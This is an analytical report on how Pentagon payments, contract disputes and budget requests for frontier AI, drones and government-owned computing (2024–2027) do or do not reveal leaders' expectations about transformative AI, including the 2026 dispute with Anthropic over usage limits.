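Leaders who were counting on private companies to develop the best AI still had to buy access to it, and what they paid might show how much they thought it was worth. In mid-2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $800 million with four developers of frontier models, and committed about $8 million of that at signing. The most recent public record for any of the four agreements, from March 2026, shows no meaningful increase.

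### The first pilots

In December 2024 the CDAO closed Task Force Lima, a group that had studied generative AI for more than a year, and opened the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to deploy the technology faster. Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell* reports that the Pentagon would put $100 million from the FY2024 and FY2025 budgets into the cell's first projects. The cell began with four pilots of frontier models, costing about $35 million in total. Two were for warfighting and two for management, and the CDAO planned to run them in 90-day steps with the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations.

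The official release, which the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing republished, also describes "sandboxes" where staff could test AI on government networks, and $40 million for small businesses working on generative AI. If the $40 million came out of the same $100 million, about $25 million was left for the sandboxes and experiments with troops.

The Pentagon had sent Congress its requests for both years before it created the cell, so the money presumably came from existing budget lines. Officials could evidently find money for frontier models without waiting two years for a new budget. But two years after the release of ChatGPT, the four pilots cost only about 1 percent of the $3.6 billion that the Pentagon counted as AI in its FY2024 and FY2025 requests.

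### Ceilings of $200 million and obligations of $2 million

The CDAO signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, according to the office's announcement (CDAO 2025). The companies were to help develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a multi-step task with little supervision.

A ceiling is the most that the Pentagon may spend under an agreement, not the amount it has obligated. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists a ceiling of $200,000,000 and an initial obligation of $1,999,998 each for three of the companies. It names one recipient as AIQ Phase LLC, which is almost certainly xAI's contracting company, since the CDAO announced xAI's award on the same day. OpenAI's initial obligation was also $1,999,998, according to the award notice reproduced by HigherGov.

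| Agreement | Announced ceiling ($ million) | Recorded obligation ($ million) | Date of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 200 | 2.0 | March 2026 |
| Anthropic | 200 | 2.0 | August 2025 |
| Google | 200 | 2.0 | August 2025 |
| xAI | 200 | 2.0 | July 2025 |
| Total | 800 | 8.0 | – |

The Pentagon had therefore committed 1 percent of the headline figure. On the day the Pentagon announced the July awards, the Army committed more in research funds to renovating buildings at a base in New Jersey ($9.97 million) than all four frontier developers received combined.

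Many large contracts begin with a small first payment, so one doesn't show that officials were reluctant. The same day's notices include an Air Force base maintenance contract worth up to $464 million, with $15,000 obligated at signing. The lack of later payments is more informative. By 31 March 2026, more than nine months into OpenAI's agreement, the Pentagon had extended it by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar. The federal record gives that potential value as $1,999,999, and the $200 million figure appears only in the original announcement.

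The records for Anthropic and Google date from August 2025, a month after signing, so they don't show whether those companies received more later. Follow-on work may also appear under new agreement numbers. For example, US Cyber Command signed a separate one-year agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training" and obligated $3.5 million, according to HigherGov. This agreement committed more money than the one with the $200 million ceiling, though it attracted far less attention.

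Across the whole federal government, the announced value of AI contracts has become a much worse guide to how much money agencies commit. Brookings, a Washington think tank, compared federal AI contracts from October 2016 to January 2022 with those from the following 20 months. The money obligated rose from $261 million to $675 million, while the potential value of the contracts rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion. Agencies had therefore committed about 74 percent of the potential value in the first group and about 15 percent in the second.

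The four agreements are best understood as cheap options. For $2 million each, the Pentagon got prototypes from four competing developers and the ability to spend up to a hundred times as much if the prototypes were good. That arrangement would suit a leader who expected transformative AI and wanted access to every major supplier, but it would suit a leader with no firm opinion at least as well, because an option lets the buyer put off the decision.

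### Where the payments appear in the budget

The first payments came from FY2025 research (RDT&E) funds, according to the award notices, which don't list the budget line. The most likely source for FY2026 is Alpha-1, the CDAO's line for shared AI development services. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*, a summary of the Pentagon's justification to Congress, describes a "Frontier AI" initiative within Alpha-1. The initiative would pay for quick prototypes with generative AI companies, set criteria for adding new pilots, and arrange department-wide purchases of generative models for networks at several classification levels.

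The summary gives no amount for the initiative. The initiative is part of a larger project that also covers data labeling, simulation and a shared cloud for American and allied forces, which includes an unclassified network supporting operations in Ukraine. The whole Alpha-1 request was $582.6 million, so the initiative could have received at most that much from this line, and probably received far less.

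The size of the request also suggests that officials did not expect to reach the ceilings soon. Spending $800 million over two years would have taken $400 million a year, more than two-thirds of the Alpha-1 request. Other offices could have paid part of this, but the CDAO's own plans left little room for such spending.

Plans to buy models for secret networks are closer to what a leader expecting general AI would want than ordinary office licenses are. But intelligence analysts work on those networks every day and would need access there even if the models only summarized reports. The summary doesn't mention agents, although the CDAO had said they were the purpose of its four agreements.

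GenAI.mil is even harder to price. The Pentagon launched this platform in December 2025 to give its staff generative AI tools, about six months after it sent Congress the FY2026 request. An AI strategy released in January 2026 made the platform one of seven "pace-setting projects" for the CDAO, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). GovCIO Media, a news site about government technology, quotes a commitment in the FY2027 budget to "continued support for the GenAI.mil platform". MeriTalk also lists the platform among the things the request would fund, but neither outlet reports a separate sum for it.

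Some of the cost of access to frontier models may be in the Alpha-1 request for FY2027, and some may be in operation and maintenance (O&M), where subscriptions are hard to trace. Washington Technology's *DOD's $66B IT budget pivots to AI and efficiency* (2026) reports that the department requested $305 million more for centrally managed software licenses in FY2026, an increase of 55.4 percent. That implies a rise from about $550 million to about $855 million. The increase can't be counted as spending on frontier models, because the category could include any software the department buys centrally and officials wrote the request before GenAI.mil existed.

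The Pentagon publishes a price for some AI software. The Maven Smart System combines information from many sensors and helps commanders choose targets. Mission Command Applications, the program that pays for its licenses, also covers engineering, outside developers and cloud computing. DefenseScoop reports planned spending of more than $103 million in FY2025 and more than $240 million in FY2026, and a request of more than $2 billion for FY2027.

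That is roughly an eightfold increase in a year when the whole defense request grew by about half. Some of the money may indirectly pay for frontier models, since the CDAO's 2025 announcement listed Maven among the platforms through which staff could use generative AI. The request is good evidence that leaders want AI in military operations as well as in offices. It is much weaker evidence that they expect general AI, because a leader could pay billions for faster targeting without expecting models to match people at most other work.

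### Why price is a poor guide to expected value

Even a complete list of payments would be weak evidence of the Pentagon's expectations about AI, because the price of access depends mainly on what it costs to supply and how hard the suppliers compete. Developers spend billions of dollars to train frontier models and then sell access to millions of customers. Each extra user costs the developer only the computing needed to answer their questions. If several companies offer models of similar quality, none can charge a customer close to what the models are worth to them.

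The companies also offered the government prices below any plausible cost. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, announced a deal for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organizations, at $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Six days later it announced an agreement with Anthropic to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Later that month, Google agreed to provide AI and cloud services at "deeply discounted prices".

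The CDAO had said in July that it was working with the GSA to use the government's combined buying power, so the Pentagon may well have benefited from these offers. Companies make them because staff who get used to a product are likely to want to keep it when the price goes up, and because having the government as a customer reassures cautious private buyers. OpenAI has since reported that more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT, and has extended eligibility to a public-sector workforce of about 23 million. A $1 price is therefore evidence of how much a seller wants the government as a customer, and almost no evidence of what the government expects from AI.

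GenAI.mil is a useful worked example because it has a published user count. DLT's *Operationalizing AI Across the DOW* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells technology to the government, reports over 1.7 million users by mid-2026. That figure may include people who used the platform only once. No price is public, so the table shows what a year would cost under four assumptions.

| Assumption | Yearly cost | Yearly cost per user |
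|---|---|---|
| A $1 deal covers the whole department | $1 | Far less than a cent |
| The $8 million obligated in 2025 covers two years | $4 million | $2.35 |
| The full $800 million in ceilings covers two years | $400 million | $235 |
| Each user costs a hypothetical $20 a month | $408 million | $240 |

The second and third rows are only for scale, because the four agreements were for prototypes and may not have paid for the platform. The cost for the same number of users ranges from $1 to $408 million, regardless of what leaders think AI will become.

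The highest cost in the table is also tiny for the Pentagon, at about 0.04 percent of the FY2026 request. According to George Washington University, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, talked in 2025 about giving AI tools to some or all of the department's 3 million people. At $20 per person a month, covering everyone would cost $720 million a year, or about 0.07 percent of the request.

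Buying at that price requires very little optimism about AI. If an hour of a staff member's time costs the department $50, a $240 subscription pays for itself by saving 4.8 hours a year, or about five and a half minutes a week. The purchase would make sense both to a manager who expected AI to save everyone ten minutes a week and to one who expected it to do most of the department's office work by 2035.

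Low spending on access is therefore not evidence against high expectations, since a leader who thinks frontier models will transform war would still take them for almost nothing if offered. Spending could become more informative if the Pentagon starts to pay by the amount of computing it uses, because an agent that works for hours costs far more to run than a chatbot that answers an occasional question. The bill would then at least reflect how much work the department gives to AI.

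### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon cared much more about the terms of access than about the price. Anthropic had loosened its usage rules for national security customers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion. But its contracts still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department to include a clause in its AI contracts allowing "any lawful use". Under such a clause, a developer could not restrict the military's use of its model beyond the limits set by law.

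According to Bot Mutiny, the break took less than two weeks. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and demanded that the company accept the new term by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

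The Pentagon typically gives the "supply-chain risk" label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic's designation covers contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems as well as the department's own purchases.

Other developers quickly offered replacements. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees that the government was willing to let the company build its own "safety stack", a set of technical safeguards around the model. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that the Pentagon also made a deal with xAI to run its Grok chatbot on classified systems. Google followed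 with its own deal in April.

The replacement agreements also contain some limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which the company updated on 2 March, includes added language that rules out domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal information bought from commercial sources. This is close to one of the two limits Anthropic had wanted to keep. The Pentagon may have cared less about what the limits were than about who would interpret them, though the contracts also had real differences.

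Critics doubted that Google's limits were enforceable. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google and OpenAI both say they share the same red lines against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If Turner is right about the contract, the Pentagon can use Google's model without a supplier's veto, which is what it had wanted from Anthropic.

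Anthropic challenged its exclusion in court, but on 25 September 2026 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington left it in force. The panel ruled 2–1 that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk under a 2018 law on procurement security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company was weighing its options after the ruling. Earlier that month, Michael had written on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

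### Whether the dispute reveals more than the payments

The amount of money at stake can't explain the dispute. The secretary personally met the head of a company whose best-known agreement with the department had a recorded obligation of $2 million, and then used a national security law against the company. Senior officials rarely do that in disputes over office software. The dispute is good evidence that they expected frontier models to matter in military operations, and strong evidence that they did not see AI as little more than a better search engine.

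It is less clear that Pentagon leaders expected general AI to transform war. One of Anthropic's two limits concerned autonomous weapons, so a leader who cared mainly about drones would also have objected to it. No military wants a supplier to decide how it may use what it has bought, and a leader who expected only modest progress in AI might still have fought over the clause for fear that other suppliers would demand the same. The administration may also have wanted to make an example of a company that had defied it in public.

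The Pentagon's decision to remove Claude is consistent with both low and high expectations for AI. A leader who thought a small lead in AI could decide a war would have a strong reason to keep every frontier developer as a supplier, so giving one up suggests that officials saw the leading models as close substitutes. But the more a military depends on a model, the more dangerous it is if the developer can restrict its use in a crisis. A leader who expected to depend on AI for almost everything would have wanted to settle whether developers could impose such restrictions early, while changing suppliers was still fairly easy.

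The second reading seems a little more plausible, because after giving up one company's models, officials sought agreements with three other frontier developers, at least one of them for classified systems. Still, a department that wanted good AI tools and disliked being refused would have behaved in much the same way.

By a rough estimate, a confrontation like this was 50 percent likely if leaders expected transformative AI and 35 percent likely if they didn't. A reader who started out 30 percent confident that they expected it should therefore become about 38 percent confident. The $2 million obligations should hardly change the estimate, since leaders would probably have signed such cheap agreements either way. The dispute is better evidence than the payments, but because it was about contract terms, it can't show how soon officials expected AI to become that important, or whether they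 had anything like AGI in mind.

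## The fiscal 2027 request for drones and government-owned computing

The requests for FY2024 to FY2026 suggested that Pentagon leaders had fairly modest expectations of AI. The published AI total stayed flat, the five-year plans contained no surge, and officials presenting the FY2026 request talked mostly about drones. On 21 April 2026, the Pentagon asked for $102.5 billion of one-time money for "next generation technology and autonomy", nearly half of it for computing. The drone money continued an existing trend, but nothing in the earlier requests pointed to the computing request.

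The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the money into four items.

| Item | Request ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | 53.6 | 52% |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | 46.0 | 45% |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | 2.4 | 2% |
| AI pace-setting projects | 0.5 | Under 1% |
| Total | 102.5 | |

The public description of AI-Enabled Deterrence is one sentence about "disruptive capabilities" and a note that the details are classified, so outsiders can't tell what it is. The $500 million for pace-setting projects is the one-time part of the Alpha-1 request. It would help automate cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance.

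### What the drone money would buy

| Part of Drone Dominance | Request ($ billion) | Share | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases and industrial signal | 16.85 | 31% | Drones for air, land, sea and underwater use |
| Counter-drone systems | 14.40 | 27% | Defenses at more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | 13.53 | 25% | Leased sites, thousands of containers and commercial transport |
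| Collaborative autonomy | 4.50 | 8% | Software that lets drones work together |
| Force generation | 4.32 | 8% | Operators, planners, exercises and upkeep |

Collaborative autonomy is the part that depends most on better AI. It includes "intent-based tasking", which presumably means that an operator gives a group of drones a goal and the software works out the steps. The FY2026 autonomy category included $1.2 billion for comparable software, so the amount nearly quadrupled. The software's share hardly changed, from 9 percent of that category to 8 percent of Drone Dominance, or 11 percent without counter-drone money, which the FY2026 category also excluded.

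A low share for software is only weak evidence that leaders expected little from it, because software costs much less to copy than a drone costs to build. But the Pentagon requested three times as much for containers, leased sites and transport as for collaborative autonomy. Its planners seem to have worried at least as much about keeping large numbers of drones supplied under attack as about autonomy, and better AI would only partly solve that supply problem.

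Recent wars could explain most of the drone request. The Department of War attributes it to lessons from recent conflicts, and the Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) ties it to the drones and air defenses used in the war with Iran. Leaders would probably have asked for many more drones even if they thought AI had stopped improving.

### From $226 million to $54.6 billion

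All of the Drone Dominance money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the office that took over Replicator in late 2025. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion article, describes Replicator as "limping along" by then, without a permanent home or steady funding. According to DroneXL (2026), Pentagon leaders moved the program to Special Operations Command after it struggled to meet its targets for delivering drones to troops.

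The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG in FY2027, about 240 times the $225.9 million DAWG received in FY2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office. The request equals nearly a sixth of the $343.7 billion that the Congressional Research Service lists for all research and development (RDT&E) that year.

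Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reports that only $1 billion of the DAWG request was in the yearly budget. The other $53.6 billion was to come through reconciliation. The yearly figure is the better guide to what leaders meant to keep paying for, and it is still more than four times what DAWG had the year before.

Most of the $39.2 billion in Drone Dominance money appears to be new, though the increase could partly be relabeling. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates and expands" oversight, with $53.6 billion for "all unmanned efforts". If the department had moved its existing drone programs into DAWG, funding for drones elsewhere should have dropped. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) gives $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, including the Drone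 Dominance money. The other $14.8 billion is more than the $13.4 billion for the whole category in FY2026, so funding elsewhere doesn't seem to have dropped. This comparison assumes that officials didn't widen the category.

The remaining $14.8 billion also depends less on one-time funding than the $13.4 billion did. Roughly 30 percent of the FY2026 category depended on reconciliation, so about $9.4 billion was yearly funding. Apart from Drone Dominance, the published list of one-time requests for FY2027 contains very little for drones, so nearly all of the $14.8 billion should be yearly funding. On that estimate, yearly funding for autonomy rose by more than half, while the Pentagon's whole yearly request rose by about 30 percent.

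Several similar drone totals were in circulation that spring:

- $53.6 billion is the one-time money for Drone Dominance, including defenses against drones.
- $54.0 billion is the total for autonomous systems across the department, without those defenses.
- $54.6 billion is DAWG's whole request.
- $74.6 billion adds all $20.6 billion of counter-drone money to the $54.0 billion. It appears as "over $74B" in the briefing slides of the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* and as $75 billion in Bloomberg Government's headline.

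The Pentagon requested all of the DAWG money as research funding, including the part for leased sites and finished drones. Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, explained that the group would buy small lots of changing designs, not "one set baseline" to buy indefinitely. That is a reasonable way to buy a product that goes out of date within a year or two. But because these purchases are counted as research, the growth in the department's research budget overstates the growth in research.

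Secretary Hegseth has also announced a new command for autonomous warfare. *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, compares its status to that of Joint Special Operations Command. The new command is better evidence that leaders expect drones to matter for a long time than the $53.6 billion is, because commands tend to outlast one-time appropriations. It gives little indication of whether they expect general AI.

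### Which figure is the AI request?

Official documents and news reports give at least four figures for the AI or computing request. The figures are consistent but cover different things.

| Figure ($ billion) | What it covers | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Equipment bought by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks | Procurement |
| 12.3 | DISA's running costs for the same program | Operation and maintenance (O&M) |
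| 29.5 | The "AI Arsenal": secure data centers and the chips to fill them, under the secretary's office | Procurement |
| 46.0 | Sovereign AI Infrastructure, the sum of the three rows above | Both |
| 58.5 | The $46.0 billion plus other AI work and the effort to connect sensors and weapons | Several |

Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* treats the $4.2 billion as the entire program because it is the only line in the procurement list with "Sovereign" in its title. The $29.5 billion is in a line called "Major Equipment", which a search for AI would miss. The name "AI Arsenal" adds to the confusion, because the Department of War's overview book uses it for the whole $46 billion, while the justification book uses it only for the $29.5 billion.

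The $58.5 billion is the widest figure and the easiest to misuse. One chapter of the overview book presents it as money for AI and for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the current name for the JADC2 effort, and another presents it simply as "investment in AI". Comparing it with the $1.8 billion AI total for FY2025 would suggest a 32-fold increase in two years. (The FY2024 technology budget also came to $58.5 billion, which is a coincidence.)

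A fairer comparison leaves out computing and uses the same scope in both years. Without computing, the FY2027 request is $12.5 billion, including $6.8 billion to build AI into military and office systems, $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related targeting network, and $2.2 billion for AI research. The comparable FY2024 request was $3.2 billion, with $1.8 billion for AI and $1.4 billion for JADC2. The request therefore grew almost fourfold in three years, while the Pentagon's whole research request grew 2.4-fold.

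The scope may have widened in the meantime, as it has before. Still, most of this growth doesn't depend on a special bill. Even if the $12.5 billion includes both of the smaller one-time AI items, at least $9.6 billion of it should be annual funding, three times the FY2024 total. This increase is probably stronger evidence of a lasting change in priorities than its size next to the $46 billion suggests.

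The figures also cover different periods. The overview book calls the $46 billion a "multi-year" investment but does not give the number of years. The Pentagon had five years to use the 2025 reconciliation money. If the $46 billion were also spread over five years, it would average $9.2 billion a year.

### What the computing money would buy

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) contains the most detailed public account of the $29.5 billion, which is one paragraph long. The department would build "hardened" data centers at several sites and install an "initial fleet" of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. The buildings would be accredited to handle the most sensitive intelligence.

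The paragraph justifying the $29.5 billion request gives no number of chips, unit cost or list of sites. By contrast, the same volume lists an average cost of $409,000 each for 13 items of radiological and nuclear defense gear. The lack of detail and the entry's title, "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal Strategy Development", suggest that officials settled on the sum before they had a detailed plan, although they may have had one and kept it secret.

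The $46 billion program has three levels: a central core, regional centers in the United States and abroad near the headquarters that direct operations, and computers in shipping containers for troops in the field. Both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would use the hardware. The name "sovereign" is not entirely accurate, because some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and run, and the overview book also describes extra commercial capacity for busy periods. Some of the $12.3 billion in running costs may be for renting that capacity. Federal Budget IQ's *DISA’s Expanding Budget* nevertheless quotes DISA's description of a "government-owned and operated AI ecosystem".

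The Department of War's main stated reason for the program is efficiency. Its offices have bought GPU clusters separately as they needed them, which the department calls "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable", and it expects central buying to remove duplication and get better prices. The overview book also gives a more ambitious purpose, to "win the AI arms race". In DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, a Pentagon official says the hardware would support AI across the federal government and cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. An official who expected steady improvement in AI, but not AGI, could sincerely give all of these reasons.

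### The request beside private spending

Private companies planned to spend far more. Early in 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Google's parent company Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Some of this is for things other than computing, such as Amazon's warehouses. The midpoints add up to about $505 billion, so the Pentagon's $46 billion is about 9 percent of one year's spending by the three companies. Averaged over five years, the Pentagon's annual amount is less than 2 percent of that total.

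The Stargate project gives a rough price for a leading AI data center. OpenAI and its partners planned to spend $500 billion on about 10 gigawatts of capacity, or $50 billion per gigawatt including chips. At that rate, the first campus, planned for about 1.2 gigawatts in Abilene, Texas, would cost about $60 billion. The Pentagon's entire request would therefore pay for roughly three-quarters of one leading campus, and the $29.5 billion for about half. The department would probably get less than that, because hardened buildings cleared for secret work cost more and it wants several of them.

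These comparisons show that the Pentagon was not trying to match the leading developers in computing power. They are less useful for judging what its leaders expected, since they could believe in AI without outspending the companies that supply it. The sum is very large by the department's own standards. It is about 25 times the last AI total the Pentagon published and nearly 80 percent of its FY2024 budget for information technology and cyberspace.

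The government could also let companies pay for data centers. In remarks published by Air University, Hegseth promised to invest heavily in computing and to draw on "hundreds of billions of dollars in private capital". *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Army offered land at nine bases to developers who would build data centers with their own power plants. Leasing land and renting computers might have provided much of the computing capacity without a $46 billion request, so the emphasis on government ownership suggests that officials also cared about control.

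### Which workload would justify it

The Pentagon does not seem to have planned to train frontier models of its own. If it had, the request would be very strong evidence that its leaders expected general AI to decide the balance of power. The mandatory overview mentions a "strategic training core", but developers usually train a frontier model on a very large number of chips in one place or a few closely linked places, and the Pentagon wanted to spread its money over several sites, overseas centers and shipping containers. The $2.2 billion for AI research would have to cover everything from military to office uses. The overview book also describes getting the latest models from American companies through GenAI.mil.

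"Training" more likely means adapting commercial models with secret data. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. Adapting a model normally takes a small fraction of the computing that training it from scratch does, so this work would not fill the planned data centers either.

Replacing scattered hardware is the use that best fits the official reasons, but it can't explain the amount requested. Offices had bought their clusters out of technology and AI budgets far smaller than $46 billion, so replacing them could not require that much. Consolidation explains why the Pentagon wanted one large program instead of many small ones, but the program's size must come from work the Pentagon was not yet doing.

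The remaining use is running models, especially on secret networks. Vincent's report on the move away from Anthropic shows that the Pentagon was already using frontier models for classified work by September 2026. In May 2026, DefenseScoop described computing power as a major bottleneck that could limit the spread of AI through the force. The request implies about $3,070 of computing per person a year if the $46 billion is spread over five years and the department's 3 million or so people.

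That is nearly 13 times the $240 price of a year's chatbot subscription, or more if only staff with access to secret networks use the computers. The true multiple is lower because intelligence agencies would share the hardware and some of the money is for buildings that would last much longer than five years. Even so, people typing questions could hardly use that much computing, though software agents that work for hours could, as could systems that search video and signals from thousands of sensors around the clock. Leaders who planned for this much use expected AI to do a large amount of military work.

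The request may be larger partly because the Pentagon wanted to depend less on suppliers. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, describes defense leaders' alarm when they realized how much they depended on Anthropic and that they could lose access. Owning the computers would make it harder for a company to cut off a model already installed on them, though the Pentagon still wouldn't own the model. This motive requires only that AI be useful enough for losing it to matter, which was plainly true by early 2026.

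### How much the request should change a reader's mind

All $46 billion depended on a reconciliation bill that nobody had written. According to Greenberg Traurig, only one earlier reconciliation bill had included defense money. Federal Budget IQ warned that requesting funds for a critical capability this way greatly increased the risk of getting little or nothing. Breaking Defense called the prospects for another bill "dim" with elections due in November.

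Leaders can easily ask for money in such a bill, since they don't have to cut another program to make room. If they had thought the computing indispensable, they could have put at least part of it in the yearly request, which was $242 billion larger than what Congress had provided for FY2026. The yearly request included nothing for the AI Arsenal, which is hard to explain if they believed the Pentagon urgently needed the machines.

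Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, told reporters that the department had put "a lot of high priority things" in the one-time request because the money could be spent more flexibly, some increases were needed only once, and some technology was changing quickly. The request also includes $47.0 billion for munitions and nearly all the money for Golden Dome, the president's missile defense project, which partly supports his explanation. So AI's placement there doesn't show that leaders cared less about it than about their other priorities.

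Leaders still had to set priorities within the one-time request. They requested 13 percent of the $350 billion for computing, almost as much as for munitions, at a time when the military was trying to refill its missile stocks. They also requested more for computing than the $36.0 billion for barracks, housing and other support for troops and their families. That is a high rank, even in a wish list, for a program that had not existed a year earlier.

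The budget line that contains the AI Arsenal has only about $1.2 billion projected for FY2028 to FY2031, for all its programs together. These projections appear to leave out one-time money, so they don't rule out another large request, and DISA might pay some of the costs from its own budget. But AI chips go out of date within a few years, so leaders who expected AI to become more important every year would have good reason to plan for replacing the "initial fleet", and this line includes almost no money for that.

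As a rough estimate, a computing request like this was 40 percent likely if leaders expected transformative AI and 20 percent likely if they did not. The 20 percent allows for an unusually large budget, a White House that favored data centers, the dispute with Anthropic and the shortage of computing power. These estimates would raise a 30 percent probability that leaders expected transformative AI to about 46 percent, a bigger change than the earlier requests or the Anthropic dispute justified. The drone request should add almost nothing, because the wars explain it well and its funding depended on the same hoped-for bill.

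The computing is strong evidence against reading the FY2026 request as a sign that leaders valued AI mainly for guiding drones, which would not take tens of billions of dollars of data centers. It is less clear that anyone had changed their mind. The AI Arsenal belongs to the office of Emil Michael, who was not in the Pentagon when Kathleen Hicks and her colleagues kept the AI total flat for FY2025. The models also improved a great deal over the next two years, and much more money seemed to be available. The flat total may therefore have fairly reflected what Hicks's Pentagon expected, even though it was a poor guide to the FY2027 request.

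## What Congress provided and what was spent

By 5 December 2026, more than two months into FY2027, Congress had provided none of the $46 billion for computing. It had passed neither a full-year defense bill nor the reconciliation bill in which the White House had put the computing money.

A budget request can be a bargaining position, since officials lose little by asking for more than they expect to get. Their choices about what to defend when Congress objects, and how to spend the money they receive, are harder to fake. But the outcomes also depend on members of Congress, who have their own views about AI and many reasons for voting that are unrelated to it.

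### Fiscal 2024 and 2025

Senate appropriators proposed adding $281 million to the Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI request for FY2024, an increase of about 16 percent, Shephard Media reported. Jon Tester, a Democratic senator, called fielding new capabilities such as AI "absolutely, unequivocally key".

That was one committee's proposal, and the final act contains no AI total to compare with it. The Pentagon's later records of its main AI development lines allow a partial comparison.

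| Budget line ($ million) | Requested | Recorded later | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO main line, FY2024 | 615.2 | 340.9 | −45% |
| The same line plus Alpha-1 and JADC2, FY2024 | 615.2 | 752.9 | +22% |
| CDAO main line, FY2025 | 371.8 | 330.3 | −11% |
| Alpha-1, FY2026 | 582.6 | 645.9 | +11% |
| JADC2, FY2026 | 297.8 | 568.6 | +91% |

The first two rows both cover FY2024. Alpha-1 and JADC2 had no lines of their own in that year's request, so how the final amount compares with the request depends on whether their money came out of the CDAO's main line. If it did, the office's development work ended the year with about $138 million more than the Pentagon had requested. Congress may have added the money, or the department may have moved it from elsewhere. Either way, there is little sign that Congress cut AI funding that year.

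The full-year stopgap for FY2025 generally kept programs at their FY2024 levels, although CSIS notes that it set different amounts for many items. The three lines together received $792 million, 5 percent more than the year before. Funding for JADC2 rose 15 percent, while funding for Alpha-1 fell slightly.

The stopgap probably hurt defense AI work less than it might seem. It still allowed new contracts within existing programs, and the first payments to the four frontier developers came from that year's research money. Starting something large, such as a data center, would have been much harder. But the Pentagon hadn't asked for anything like that in FY2025, so the flat result is very weak evidence of what anyone expected.

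### The 2025 reconciliation law and fiscal 2026

Congress funded AI and low-cost drones, among other priorities, in the reconciliation law of July 2025 (Public Law 119-21), according to *The State of Defense Appropriations*, an October 2025 newsletter. Congress provided this one-time money for FY2026 months before it passed that year's defense bill.

Shortly before the law passed, the Pentagon published a list showing how it planned to divide the money. The three AI items totaled $895 million: $500 million for Cyber Command, $250 million for an "artificial intelligence ecosystem" and $145 million for drones and naval systems. About $4.2 billion more was for drones, unmanned vessels and related work, nearly half of it for small and medium surface vessels. Together, these items come to about $5.1 billion, or 4.5 percent of the $113.3 billion in one-time money that the Pentagon planned to use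 in FY2026.

The Pentagon took most of its list from a House committee's draft, and it isn't clear who first wanted the items. Some of the AI money may therefore reflect what legislators expected from AI, or what companies had told them, more than any forecast inside the department.

House appropriators also wrote their yearly bill for FY2026 without waiting for the president's request, according to the same newsletter. Defense-Aerospace's *Will lawmakers finish a full-year FY26 defense appropriation* puts the House bill at $831.5 billion and the Senate bill at about $852.5 billion, roughly $21.7 billion above the yearly request. The two chambers didn't agree in time, and the government shut down for 43 days. President Trump signed the final defense appropriations on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year.

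Together, the CDAO's main line, Alpha-1, and JADC2 received $1.23 billion, 38 percent more than the Pentagon had requested, and most of the increase went to JADC2. These figures include reconciliation money, so part of the increase may reflect how the Pentagon chose to use that money.

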